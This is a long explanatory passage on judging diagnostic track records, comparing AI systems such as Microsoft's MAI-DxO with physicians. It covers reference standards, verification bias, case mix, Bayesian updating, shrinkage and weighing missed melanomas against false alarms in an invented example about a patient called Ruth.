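Every number in the table depends on the pathologists being right. Pathologists sometimes disagree about borderline moles, and if one of them wrongly reports a melanoma, a diagnostician who correctly cleared the mole is recorded as having missed it. Errors like this make a comparison less precise, but they don't usually favour one side.

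A track record is less reliable if the reference standard depends on one of the diagnosticians. If a panel of dermatologists settles the answers by looking at the same photographs, an AI system that notices something the panel overlooked is marked wrong, while a dermatologist with training similar to the panel's has an advantage. A pathologist who knows that the AI flagged a mole may also lean towards melanoma in a doubtful case. The best reference standard is evidence that neither diagnostician had, such as tissue or the later course of the illness, judged by someone who doesn't know their diagnoses.

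The same model can also have a strong or a mediocre record depending on which answer evaluators choose to score. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but weaker at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. For a patient at the start of an illness, who needs to know what to test for, the record on differential diagnosis is probably more relevant.

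### What happened to the people sent home

In ordinary care, most people who get the all-clear on a mole never have it biopsied. A record that counts only the moles pathologists examined has verification bias, because whether a case is counted depends on the diagnosis the record is supposed to check.

The dermatologist in the table flags 139 moles (44 melanomas and 95 harmless ones) and clears 861 (6 melanomas and 855 harmless ones). Say that pathologists examine every flagged mole but only a random third of the cleared ones, which gives them 2 of the missed melanomas and 285 of the harmless moles:

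| | True figure | Figure from biopsied moles only |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 44 of 50, or 88% | 44 of 46, or 96% |
| Specificity | 855 of 950, or 90% | 285 of 380, or 75% |

The dermatologist now looks better at finding melanomas and worse at clearing harmless moles. If pathologists examined none of the cleared moles, the measured sensitivity would be 100%, even for a careless dermatologist.

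Because researchers checked a random third of the cleared moles, they can correct this record by multiplying those counts by three. In ordinary care, the choice of which moles to check isn't random. A doctor may biopsy a mole that looked harmless because the patient insisted or because something about it seemed slightly off, so nobody knows what number to multiply by.

The alternative is to follow the people who were given an all-clear and see who is later found to have cancer. This works if the follow-up is long enough and reaches nearly everybody. A study that stops after one year will count an all-clear as correct even if a slow-growing melanoma surfaces after three. So when a company or clinic advertises a high sensitivity, it helps to know how many people got an all-clear, and whether and how their outcomes were checked.

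### How hard the cases were, and who was left out

Physicians' scores depend heavily on the cases. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, expert physicians correctly diagnosed 92% of a set of emergency department cases. In Microsoft's test of a system called MAI-DxO, described below, experienced generalists correctly diagnosed about 20%. The difference must come largely from the cases, because Microsoft picked its set from a journal series that publishes difficult ones.

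Easy cases also hide differences in skill, because when everyone scores above 90%, neither side can score much higher than the other. Three versions of ChatGPT scored between 97% and 99% on the emergency cases, and the study found no clear evidence that they were better diagnosticians than the physicians.

Case mix can change sensitivity as well as overall accuracy. A large, black, ragged melanoma is easier to recognise than a small early one. If most of the 50 melanomas in a record were large and advanced, its 94% sensitivity would be higher than the chance of catching an early melanoma on Ruth's calf.

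Researchers can also make a test easier by leaving out cases or participants. An app's developer might discard blurred photographs before scoring, although the people who took them still need an answer. For *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, researchers recruited 30 gastroenterologists to diagnose 67 cases, then excluded eight who answered fewer than 40% of the questions. Those eight had supplied only 118 of the 1,401 responses, so including them would hardly change the physicians' average. But nobody knows how they would have done on the cases they skipped, and if they gave up because the cases were hard, the average for the remaining 22 overstates how well gastroenterologists diagnose such cases.

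### Whether both sides had the same task

In the same study, the language models offered an average of 4.4 to 5.6 possible diagnoses per question, while the physicians offered 1.4. A score that gives credit whenever the right diagnosis appears anywhere on the list would favor the models because their lists were longer. The researchers had also asked the models for a single most likely diagnosis, which allows a fairer comparison.

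The tools each side may use matter just as much. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone and then again with a language model's suggestions. They could not consult references between rounds. This restriction helps isolate the effect of the suggestions, since a physician might otherwise improve because of something found in a textbook. But it makes the results a poor guide to whether a patient with a rare disease should prefer the model to a doctor, because a doctor who doesn't recognise a disease would normally look it up.

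### MAI-DxO

Microsoft's results show how much the conditions of a comparison can matter. In June 2025, King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. When *Science* published the study on 22 October 2026, the system was only "more than twice" as accurate as physicians, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The system's score had hardly changed, but the physicians in the new comparison could look things up.

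*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the paper, used 304 consecutive cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series in which hospital doctors work through a puzzling patient. The diagnostician, human or AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. If the diagnostician orders a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Another model, the judge, compares the final answer with the published diagnosis and scores it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

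MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests and one checks for mistakes. The human competitors in the 2025 version were 21 generalists from the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. They used the same chat window as the AI and averaged 20% accuracy.

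EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the *Science* results. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases. Physicians diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The reference standard is good, since the published diagnoses rest on the hospital's full investigation. The judge looks more questionable because it was o3, the OpenAI model that also produced MAI-DxO's main results in 2025. Microsoft's physicians regraded 56 of the AI's answers and 56 of the humans'. They disagreed with the judge about five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those. Physicians also reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave the diagnosis away. Microsoft ran these checks itself, but it would take far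 bigger errors to explain a gap of 47 percentage points.

The journal cases included no healthy people, and Nori and colleagues say they therefore could not measure false positives. The table of moles would have the same gap if it listed only its 50 melanomas. A tendency to diagnose exotic diseases in people with ordinary complaints would not have counted against MAI-DxO in this test, even though family doctors spend much of their day seeing such patients.

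**Rare diseases.** The subtitle of The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the system was "finding zebras, not recognising horses" (zebras are medical slang for rare diseases). The emergency cases in the *Science* paper partly answer this. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, explains that these cases come from anonymised hospital records. The AI's lead shrank from 47 points to 33 but was still large. However, people whose emergency visit ended in such a record were probably ill, so the false alarm rate remains unknown.

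**Reference books and time.** In 2025 the researchers barred physicians from searching online because the journal cases and their answers can be found there. The concern was reasonable, but the researchers acknowledged that the ban made the test unlike a doctor's work. Allowing references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, so the ban explained a meaningful part of the gap but not most of it. The physicians in the 2025 version also averaged only 11.8 minutes per case. They had no time limit, but the researchers had asked them to finish as many cases as possible. In practice, a doctor with a baffling patient would often take days and call a colleague.

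The AI might have had an unfair advantage if its training data included the cases. To test for this, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the rest. The physicians were given only these 56 cases and completed an average of 36 each. The cases came in random order, so the physicians are unlikely to have skipped mainly the hard ones.

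The physicians were generalists working alone. Nori and colleagues reply that no single doctor could master such a range of cases, and they ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with a whole hospital team. The cases partly show how a team would do, since doctors eventually solved each one, usually with several doctors involved, specialist help and many tests. Cases that nobody solved aren't published with an answer to score against. So 36% is a reasonable estimate of how often one generalist would diagnose such cases correctly in a short sitting, but it badly underestimates what a patient can expect after a few referrals. The AI might still reach the diagnosis sooner and at lower cost.

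*Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, a physician's commentary (Yesil, 2026), argues that the accuracy comes largely from the underlying language models rather than from Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors. The 2025 figures support this for the strongest model, o3, which scored 78.6% on its own and 81.9% with the standard panel, a difference that could be due to chance. The panel did clearly cut the estimated cost of tests, from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. It improved accuracy more for weaker models, and the average gain across models was 11 percentage points. A patient who hears that a clinic uses MAI-DxO should therefore ask which model it runs on.

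Yesil also points out that simulated files lack the noise and missing data of a real hospital. Dominic King, who leads the Microsoft team, made a similar complaint to Reuters about older tests based on multiple-choice questions: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." MAI-DxO does have to gather the facts itself, which is an improvement on those tests. But the gatekeeper answers every sensible question accurately and in clinical language, while real patients forget when their pain started or don't mention the herbal tablets they take.

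Another *Science* study, from April 2026, got closer to real care. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave OpenAI's o1 model actual cases from the hospital's emergency department. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), they graded its diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that o1 outperformed experienced doctors on these cases. The hospital had already treated the patients, though, so nobody acted on the AI's answers. According to EconoTimes, which gives no start date, Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians reach independently.

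### MASAI, a trial that followed patients

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening addresses a different kind of question because the women in it actually received the care being tested. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read the riskiest, with suspicious areas marked.

The earlier finding that AI-supported screening detected more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0) was encouraging but incomplete, because a clinic can detect more cancers that would never have caused trouble while still missing the dangerous ones. To learn about misses, the researchers had to wait and count interval cancers, here meaning those found between a clear mammogram and the next one due. A 2026 conference report in The Pathologist gives the interval cancer rate as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

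These two counts together give the sensitivity of screening, which the first count alone could not. With AI, screening found 6.4 of about 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, or roughly 80%. Without AI, it found 5.0 of 6.76, or roughly 74%.

The difference in interval cancers is small, about 11 women out of 53,000, and could be due to chance. The trial's formal conclusion was that AI-supported screening was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin the researchers had fixed beforehand. That is less striking than 83% against 36%, but MASAI does much better on the checks. The women were ordinary participants in a screening programme, nearly all of them healthy, so false alarms counted. Follow-up included women with clear mammograms as well as those called back. Randomisation made the two groups alike, and the radiologists worked as they normally would. A woman deciding whether to accept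 this form of screening can therefore rely on MASAI's result more than a patient with an unexplained fever can rely on MAI-DxO's.

MASAI hasn't shown that fewer women die, which would take many more years and probably more women.

### Skill and willingness to call disease

A record can pass all these checks and still mislead Ruth about who is better at recognising melanoma. The AI in the invented table misses fewer melanomas than the dermatologist but raises more false alarms. It may be better at distinguishing melanomas from other lesions, or it may be no better and simply flag lesions on weaker evidence.

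A simple model separates skill from willingness to call disease. Suppose each diagnostician gives every mole a suspicion score and flags those above a cut-off. The scores of harmless moles form a bell curve, and those of melanomas form another of the same width, centred higher on the scale. Skill is the distance between the centres of the curves, and the cut-off reflects willingness to call disease. In this model, the AI's sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 80% imply that its curves are 2.40 standard deviations apart, while the dermatologist's 88% and 90% imply a distance of 2.46.

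Under this model, the two are almost equally skilled. If the dermatologist flagged 20% of harmless moles, as the AI does, the dermatologist would catch about 95% of the melanomas. The AI's apparent advantage in catching cancer comes entirely from its lower cut-off. Real suspicion scores may not follow bell curves, but a fair comparison still has to account for the cut-off.

Real physicians differ in both respects, and in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, the economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) found a way to separate the two. They studied radiologists who look for pneumonia on chest X-rays in the US veterans' health system. Emergency patients there are largely assigned to whichever radiologist is on duty, so radiologists at the same hospital see similar patients, and case mix can't explain much of the difference between them. The economists counted a miss when a patient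 left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one soon afterwards. They could not count false alarms this way, because a patient who takes antibiotics for a pneumonia that was never there gets better anyway.

Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases on average, whereas they would have missed fewer if radiologists had differed only in their willingness to diagnose it. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%. The economists attribute 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates to differences in skill.

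They argue that less skilled radiologists have good reason to diagnose disease more often, because they are less sure what they are looking at and missing a pneumonia is much worse than prescribing unnecessary antibiotics. Similarly, a dermatologist who removes many moles may be careful or may have trouble telling which ones are dangerous. The number of melanomas found doesn't show which explanation is right, so Ruth would need to know both how many melanomas were missed and how many harmless moles were removed, among patients similar to those the dermatologist's colleagues see.

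The effect of the cut-off is easier to measure for an AI system than for a dermatologist. The system's developer can run the same stored photographs through it at every possible cut-off and publish how sensitivity and specificity trade off. A dermatologist can't reread a thousand moles using a more cautious cut-off, so their record contains only one, which may have shifted over the years.

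## Working out how much a record should change belief

In the invented comparison, the AI found 47 of 50 melanomas and the dermatologist found 44. Even if every count is correct, luck could explain a difference of three. Ruth wants to know what share of melanomas each would catch in the long run, but she can estimate that only roughly from 50 cases. Bayesian updating is the standard way to work out how much the record should change her belief about each source. She starts with a belief, then revises it by an amount that depends on how much evidence the record contains.

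### From a record to an expected success rate

Ruth doesn't know a source's true success rate, so she spreads her belief over all rates from 0 to 100%. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that a Beta(a, b) belief about an event is equivalent to having seen it happen a times in a + b trials. If the event is a correct diagnosis, a is the number of imaginary successes and b the number of imaginary failures.

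This starting belief is the prior. It stands for whatever Ruth has reason to expect before she looks at the source's own record, for instance because she knows how well other dermatologists do. Suppose she then learns of s correct diagnoses and f wrong ones. She adds them to the imaginary cases, and her new belief, the posterior, is Beta(a + s, b + f). Its mean is:

Expected success rate = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

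This is also the probability that the source will be right about the next patient, provided that the next patient resembles the earlier ones.

Say Ruth's prior is Beta(8, 2). She expects the source to be right 80% of the time, and holds that view about as firmly as if she had watched it diagnose ten cases. The source then gets 18 of 20 cases right. Her new estimate is (8 + 18) / (10 + 20), or 86.7%. That is below the 90% in the record because her prior counts as 10 of the 30 cases.

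| Record so far | Expected success rate | After one more error | After one more success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 right out of 20 | 86.7% | 83.9% | 87.1% |
| 900 right out of 1,000 | 89.9% | 89.8% | 89.9% |

After one more error, the source with the short record drops 2.8 percentage points, compared with less than a tenth of a point for the source with the long record. The same mistake should therefore matter about 30 times as much when the record is short.

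An error should also move Ruth more than a success does. With the short record, a success adds only 0.4 points, because a correct diagnosis is what she expected anyway, and it takes seven of them to make up for one error. That may look harsh, but successes also come along more often. If the source really is right 86.7% of the time, the small rises and the large falls cancel out on average. (People's actual reactions to errors are another matter, which a later section takes up.)

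For a diagnosis, Ruth should do this calculation twice, once for people with the disease and once for people without it, because a single success rate would mix misses with false alarms.

### The range that 50 melanomas leave open

An expected rate does not show how far it might be from the true rate. Finding 47 of 50 melanomas is compatible with a true sensitivity of roughly 84% to 98%, and finding 44 of 50 with roughly 76% to 94%. These are 95% intervals, meaning that intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests.

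The two sensitivity ranges overlap a good deal. The specificity ranges, based on 950 harmless moles, don't overlap, at 77% to 82% for the AI and 88% to 92% for the dermatologist. So the record is strong evidence that the dermatologist raises fewer false alarms, and much weaker evidence that the AI catches more melanomas. If Ruth starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every possible sensitivity as equally likely, and treats the two records as independent, the probability that the AI has the higher sensitivity is about 84%.

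*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this sort of calculation for comparing AI models on small tests, because the usual textbook margin of error assumes a large sample. For 47 out of 50, the textbook formula gives a range of 87% to 101%, and for 50 out of 50 it gives a margin of zero. In the paper's simulations with 100 test cases, the formula's "95%" ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The ranges above for the melanomas come from the Wilson score method, one of the alternatives that performed well in the simulations.

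The AI and the dermatologist read the same moles, but Ruth can't tell from the totals of 47 and 44 which melanomas each of them missed, as she could from a full record. If the AI's three misses were all among the dermatologist's six, then the AI caught three melanomas that the dermatologist missed, and the dermatologist caught none that the AI missed. If they missed entirely different melanomas, the AI caught six that the dermatologist missed, and the dermatologist caught three that the AI missed. If the two were equally good, three such differences would all favor the same reader about one time in four, and nine would split at least as unevenly as six to three about half the time. Both results are therefore weak evidence that the AI is better, though three to nil is somewhat stronger.

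Real studies of melanoma are often not much larger. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, tested an AI on 603 lesions that dermatologists at a New York cancer centre had already decided to biopsy. The AI flagged 92 of the 95 melanomas, a sensitivity of 96.8% (95% interval 91.1% to 98.9%). Across that range, it would miss between about one melanoma in ninety and nearly one in eleven.

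### Records with no errors

A source with a perfect record may still make mistakes. If something hasn't happened in n cases, the upper end of the 95% interval for its probability is about 3/n, as long as n is more than 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) offered this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

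A source that errs with probability p gets through n cases without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a reader who found all 50 melanomas in a test could still miss 6% of melanomas in the long run.

Ruth's dermatologist called two moles harmless, and neither caused any problems. Two cases are too few for the rule, but the calculation behind it still works. A dermatologist whose all-clears were wrong 78% of the time would get two in a row right about one time in 20. Nobody believes a dermatologist is that bad, but that is almost entirely because of what people know about dermatologists in general, rather than because of Ruth's two moles.

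The rule gives a pessimistic limit, and using it as an estimate can do harm. Winkler and colleagues took up the problem after Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The experimental screening programme had tested about 13,000 babies before her, all correctly negative. If that record meant that false positives never happen, Casey certainly had the disorder, but if the false-positive rate was 3 in 13,000, the rule's limit, the chance that she had it was only 1.8%.

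Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior of Beta(1, 999) for the false-positive rate, after researching the test and consulting medical experts. Adding the 13,000 correct negatives gave an expected rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% chance that Casey had the disorder. The rule of three had understated this chance by about two-thirds because it used a pessimistic false-positive rate, which had seemed cautious. The expected rate is the right one for calculating the chance that a particular diagnosis is correct.

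### Short records and the group average

In the updating formula, the expected rate is a weighted average of the source's observed rate and the prior mean. The weight on the observed rate is n / (n + a + b), where n is the number of cases in the record. With a Beta(8, 2) prior, a record of 20 cases gets two thirds of the weight and a record of 1,000 cases gets 99%. When the prior mean is a group's average, the estimate is pulled towards that average, which statisticians call shrinkage.

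In the earlier mammography example, a radiologist who caught 12 of 15 cancers in a year had a sensitivity of 80%, and one who caught 9 had 60%. A Beta(32, 18) prior roughly matches the average sensitivity of 63.9% in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* and the range across its radiologists. With this prior, the two radiologists' expected sensitivities are 67.7% and 63.1%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to less than 5. Even that gap may be too large, because luck probably widened the range used to set the prior.

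Regression to the mean follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose dermatologists' true success rates in a large clinic follow a Beta(8, 2) distribution, and one dermatologist gets 20 out of 20 while another gets 12 out of 20. The formula gives expected success rates next time of 93% for the first and 67% for the second. The first will therefore probably do worse and the second better, even if neither's skill changes. If the clinic sent the second on a course, it might wrongly credit the course for the improvement.

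*The Unreliability of Individual Physician "Report Cards"* (Hofer, Hayward and colleagues, 1999) showed that short records can mislead badly. The study compared 232 physicians on hospital admissions, clinic visits, laboratory use and blood sugar control among 3,642 of their patients with type 2 diabetes. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, differences between physicians explained at most 4% of the variation in any of these measures, and the rest came from the patients or from chance.

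They then calculated the reliability of each measure, meaning the share of the variation between physicians' scores that reflects real differences in practice. For a typical physician it was never above 0.40, and people who use such scores to judge individuals often want at least 0.80. Reaching 0.80 would take more than 100 diabetic patients per physician. At the one site with full records, over 90% of primary care physicians had fewer than 60 such patients.

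Reliability is the same quantity as the weight in the shrinkage formula. If physicians account for 4% of the variation, the group average should get as much weight as 24 patients. The record of a physician with 16 patients then gets a weight of 16/40, or 0.40, and that of a physician with 100 patients gets 100/124, or 0.81. Shrinkage also changes the practical conclusions. In the raw figures, physicians at the 90th percentile of laboratory spending spent $113 more per patient each year than those at the 10th. After Hofer and colleagues adjusted for reliability, the difference was about $40.

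Their simulation also estimated the effect of regression to the mean. They took the 10% of physicians whose patients had the worst blood sugar in 1991 and replaced each physician's one to three worst patients with average ones. The physicians' 1992 scores improved substantially, but about half of the improvement would have happened without replacing any patients.

Diagnostic skill might show up more clearly than skill at controlling blood sugar, which depends a lot on the patient. The radiologists who read identical mammograms certainly differed by more than 4%. But cancers are rare in screening, so it takes many mammograms to measure a radiologist's detection rate. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a radiologist with a typical cancer detection rate must read 2,770 mammograms before anyone can be 95% confident that the rate is above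 the lowest tenth of US radiologists. That many mammograms contain only about 12 detected cancers, and the average US radiologist reads 1,777 mammograms a year. For the share of women called back, 120 mammograms are enough, because callbacks are much more common. At the practice in the study, two of the four radiologists fell below the benchmark for cancer detection in a single year, but all four were clearly above it over three years.

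A short record can make a bad performer look acceptable or a good one look bad. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) examined the death rates that England's NHS publishes for surgeons. The median surgeon had done 55 colon cancer operations in three years, and 3% of patients died within 90 days. Of 100 surgeons with a true death rate three times that high, only about 20 would stand out from the average. For thyroid operations, where deaths are much rarer, a whole career would probably be too short to detect a surgeon with five times the usual rate. Broader measures of surgical results may be no more reliable. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* (2020) describes an analysis of 2,724 physicians in Illinois in which the median reliability was 0.1.

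So the average accuracy of dermatologists may predict the accuracy of Ruth's dermatologist better than a short personal record would. The record of an AI system with tens of thousands of scored cases needs hardly any shrinkage toward the average.

### Choosing between the AI and the dermatologist

Ruth's choice of reader depends on how bad a missed melanoma is compared with a false alarm, as well as on each reader's accuracy. The AI raises about 32 more false alarms for each extra melanoma it catches, so it is the better reader for her if one missed melanoma is worse than that many false alarms. Otherwise, the dermatologist is better.

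Few people could say offhand how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as a missed melanoma. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) describes an easier way to ask. Suppose a man would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer was at least 20%. At exactly 20%, he is indifferent, and four men like him would have an unnecessary biopsy for each one with cancer, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 5% implies a ratio of 19, and a threshold of 3% a ratio of about 32. Ruth should therefore prefer the AI if she would want a biopsy at a risk below about 3%, and the dermatologist if she would want one only at a higher risk.

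The same method gives each reader a score called net benefit, which is the number of cancers found minus the number of false alarms divided by the harm ratio. At a threshold of 5%, where the harm ratio is 19, the AI scores 47 − 190/19, or 37 melanomas per 1,000 people, the dermatologist scores 39, and biopsying everybody scores zero. At a threshold of 2%, where the harm ratio is 49, the AI scores 43 and the dermatologist 42. Marchetti and colleagues regard thresholds from 2% to 20% as relevant to melanoma biopsies, so two sensible patients could pick different readers from the same table.

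The break-even ratio of 32 is uncertain because it depends on a difference of only three melanomas. If Ruth starts with the same prior for both readers, say Beta(18, 2) for sensitivity, the AI's expected advantage shrinks to about two melanomas per 1,000 people. The number of false alarms hardly changes, so the break-even ratio rises to about 44. These expected numbers are all she needs if she has to choose today. The width of the intervals matters if she can wait for more evidence, because wider intervals mean new cases could change the answer more easily.

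Surveys differ widely on how the public would set the ratio. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (2013), 75 patients and 50 professionals chose between two versions of a bowel scan, one of which found more cancers but raised more false alarms. The typical participant would accept a 45-point drop in specificity for a 10-point gain in sensitivity for cancer. Only 2 in 1,000 people in the scenario had cancer, so that works out at 2,250 false alarms for each extra cancer found. Patients would accept a much larger drop than professionals (85 points against 25). Some participants may not have realised how many false alarms they were accepting for each extra cancer found, since 45 points for 10 sounds much milder than 2,250 to one.

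Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 UK adults to choose between imaginary screening programmes. Their estimates imply that participants treated one missed cancer as about as bad as ten false alarms. But the survey listed deaths separately, so participants may have thought of a missed cancer mainly as a delay. Only about a quarter of participants weighed benefits against harms at all. Around two thirds wanted screening almost regardless, and would probably have chosen it even if it did only harm. A break-even ratio is not much use to somebody who thinks like that, but Ruth can use it to see what she would give up by preferring "the one that misses least".

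### What a second opinion adds

Ruth could also consult both the AI and the dermatologist. The example of two all-clears showed that a second reader with the same blind spots adds nothing, and this also holds when she is choosing the best policy for biopsies. At one extreme, the two readers' errors are unrelated, so the AI is as likely to miss a melanoma that the dermatologist catches as one that the dermatologist misses. At the other, the errors are nested, so the dermatologist misses every melanoma that the AI misses and three others, while the AI raises every false alarm that the dermatologist raises and 95 others.

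| | Melanomas missed, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3 | 190 |
| Dermatologist alone | 6 | 95 |
| Unrelated errors, biopsy if either flags the mole | 0.4 | 266 |
| Unrelated errors, biopsy only if both flag it | 8.6 | 19 |
| Nested errors, biopsy if either flags the mole | 3 | 190 |
| Nested errors, biopsy only if both flag it | 6 | 95 |

If the errors are nested, Ruth gains nothing by consulting both readers instead of choosing one. If the errors are unrelated, she gains two new options, and the better one depends on her harm ratio. If a missed melanoma is as bad as 49 false alarms, she should have a biopsy when either reader flags the mole. The total harm per 1,000 people then equals that of 284 false alarms, compared with 337 for the AI alone. At a ratio of 19, she does best to have a biopsy only when both flag it (183, compared with 209 for the dermatologist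 alone). This is because a mole that only one of them flags has about a 3% chance of being a melanoma, which is below the 5% at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile for her.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, call this gain over the better single source the "value of rational complementation". In the example, it is worth as much as avoiding 53 false alarms per 1,000 people at the higher ratio and 26 at the lower one, but it is worth nothing if the errors are nested. Ruth can weigh this gain against the trouble of getting the second reading. At the lower ratio, only the 139 people whom the dermatologist flags need an AI reading, because no AI result could change the decision for anybody else. For each of those 139, the reading is worth as much as avoiding about a fifth of an unnecessary biopsy. That easily justifies taking a photograph,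 but it may not justify taking a day off work.

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong, which nobody can do without already knowing the answer. Guo and colleagues define it as how often an ideal decision-maker, who updates correctly on all the available information, would side with the AI when it and the human disagree. If the AI's and the human's errors are unrelated, this decision-maker would side with the AI in 69% of disagreements at a harm ratio of 49 and in 31% at a ratio of 19. The right amount of reliance therefore depends on the patient's values and on the two records.

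*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020) reports how often dermatologists and an AI were wrong about the same images in a test with 94 images of possible melanomas. On average, the dermatologist and the AI were both wrong on 7, only the dermatologist was wrong on 25, and only the AI was wrong on 10. If the errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 6. The AI was therefore right on most of the images that the dermatologists got wrong, which makes it a potentially valuable second reader. *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?* (2026), a study of nail disorders, found no agreement between dermatologists and AI systems on which cases they got right, although the margin of error was very wide.

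Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, found much more overlap. They trained five image-recognition networks on a public collection of skin images, and all five misclassified the same 823 images. Chance alone would have produced about three such images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that all five networks had classified correctly. Their accuracy was 29.6% on the images the networks had misclassified and 66.2% on the others.

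Comparing images that every network got wrong with images that every network got right exaggerates the overlap, since most images probably fall in between. Still, the comparison suggests that a second reading helps least with the most ambiguous photographs. Some of the difficult images were blurred, and for those Ruth would gain more from a better photograph.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

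The choice of prior matters when the record is short. After 18 correct diagnoses out of 20, Beta(8, 2) gives an expected rate of 86.7%, but a more sceptical Beta(5, 5) gives 76.7%. After 900 out of 1,000, the two estimates differ by less than a third of a percentage point. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior so that the test results alone determine the answer, and they warn that a prior that favours some rates over others can introduce bias. Winkler and colleagues argue, in effect, that a flat prior also reflects an opinion. For a dermatologist's sensitivity, it would mean a 50% chance that the dermatologist detects fewer than half of cases, which hardly anyone believes.

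A group average from an independent study is usually a better starting point than a flat prior or a hunch. But Ruth should be careful not to count the same evidence twice, as she would if she set a high prior because of a company's advertised accuracy and then added the cases behind that figure.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. The 603 lesions in Marchetti's study came from 435 people, and one dermatologist contributed 389 of the lesions. Two moles on the same sun-damaged back, photographed with the same camera, are likely to be similarly easy or hard to diagnose. Suppose the 50 melanomas in the invented record came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.25 between results within a group. They would provide only as much information as 25 independent cases, and the range for the AI's sensitivity would widen from 84–98% to about 78–99%. A large record can also provide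 less information than the same number of independent cases if most of the patients came from a few similar clinics.

Finally, the formula counts every error as one failure, although some errors are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that a source is careless. On a blurred, ambiguous image, a careful reader might be wrong 70% of the time and a careless one 80%, so an error raises her estimate only from 10% to 11%. On an obvious melanoma, a careful reader might be wrong 2% of the time and a careless one 20%, so a single error raises her estimate from 10% to 53%.

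The cause of an error can matter even more for an AI system, because every copy of the system will tend to repeat the error. If the AI missed a melanoma because a hair lay across the dark edge, that one miss in a record of 10,000 cases barely changes its overall sensitivity. But the miss should still worry Ruth a good deal if the mole on her calf has a hair across it.

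## Deciding whether a past record applies to this patient and this version

The updating formula works only if the next patient resembles the earlier ones, and Ruth may not. She took her photograph on a phone in a dim bathroom, and most of the people tested may have had lighter skin than hers. The company may also have updated the software since the test. So the rate in the AI's record may be wrong for her even if every case was counted correctly.

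Suppose a system diagnosed 900 of 1,000 moles correctly. Of the 800 that were clearly visible, it got 760 right (95%). Hair partly covered the other 200, and it got 140 of those right (70%). The overall rate of 90% is wrong for both kinds of mole. A patient whose mole is partly covered by hair should expect the system to have a 70% chance of being right. In a clinic where hair partly covers half the moles, the same system would be right 82.5% of the time.

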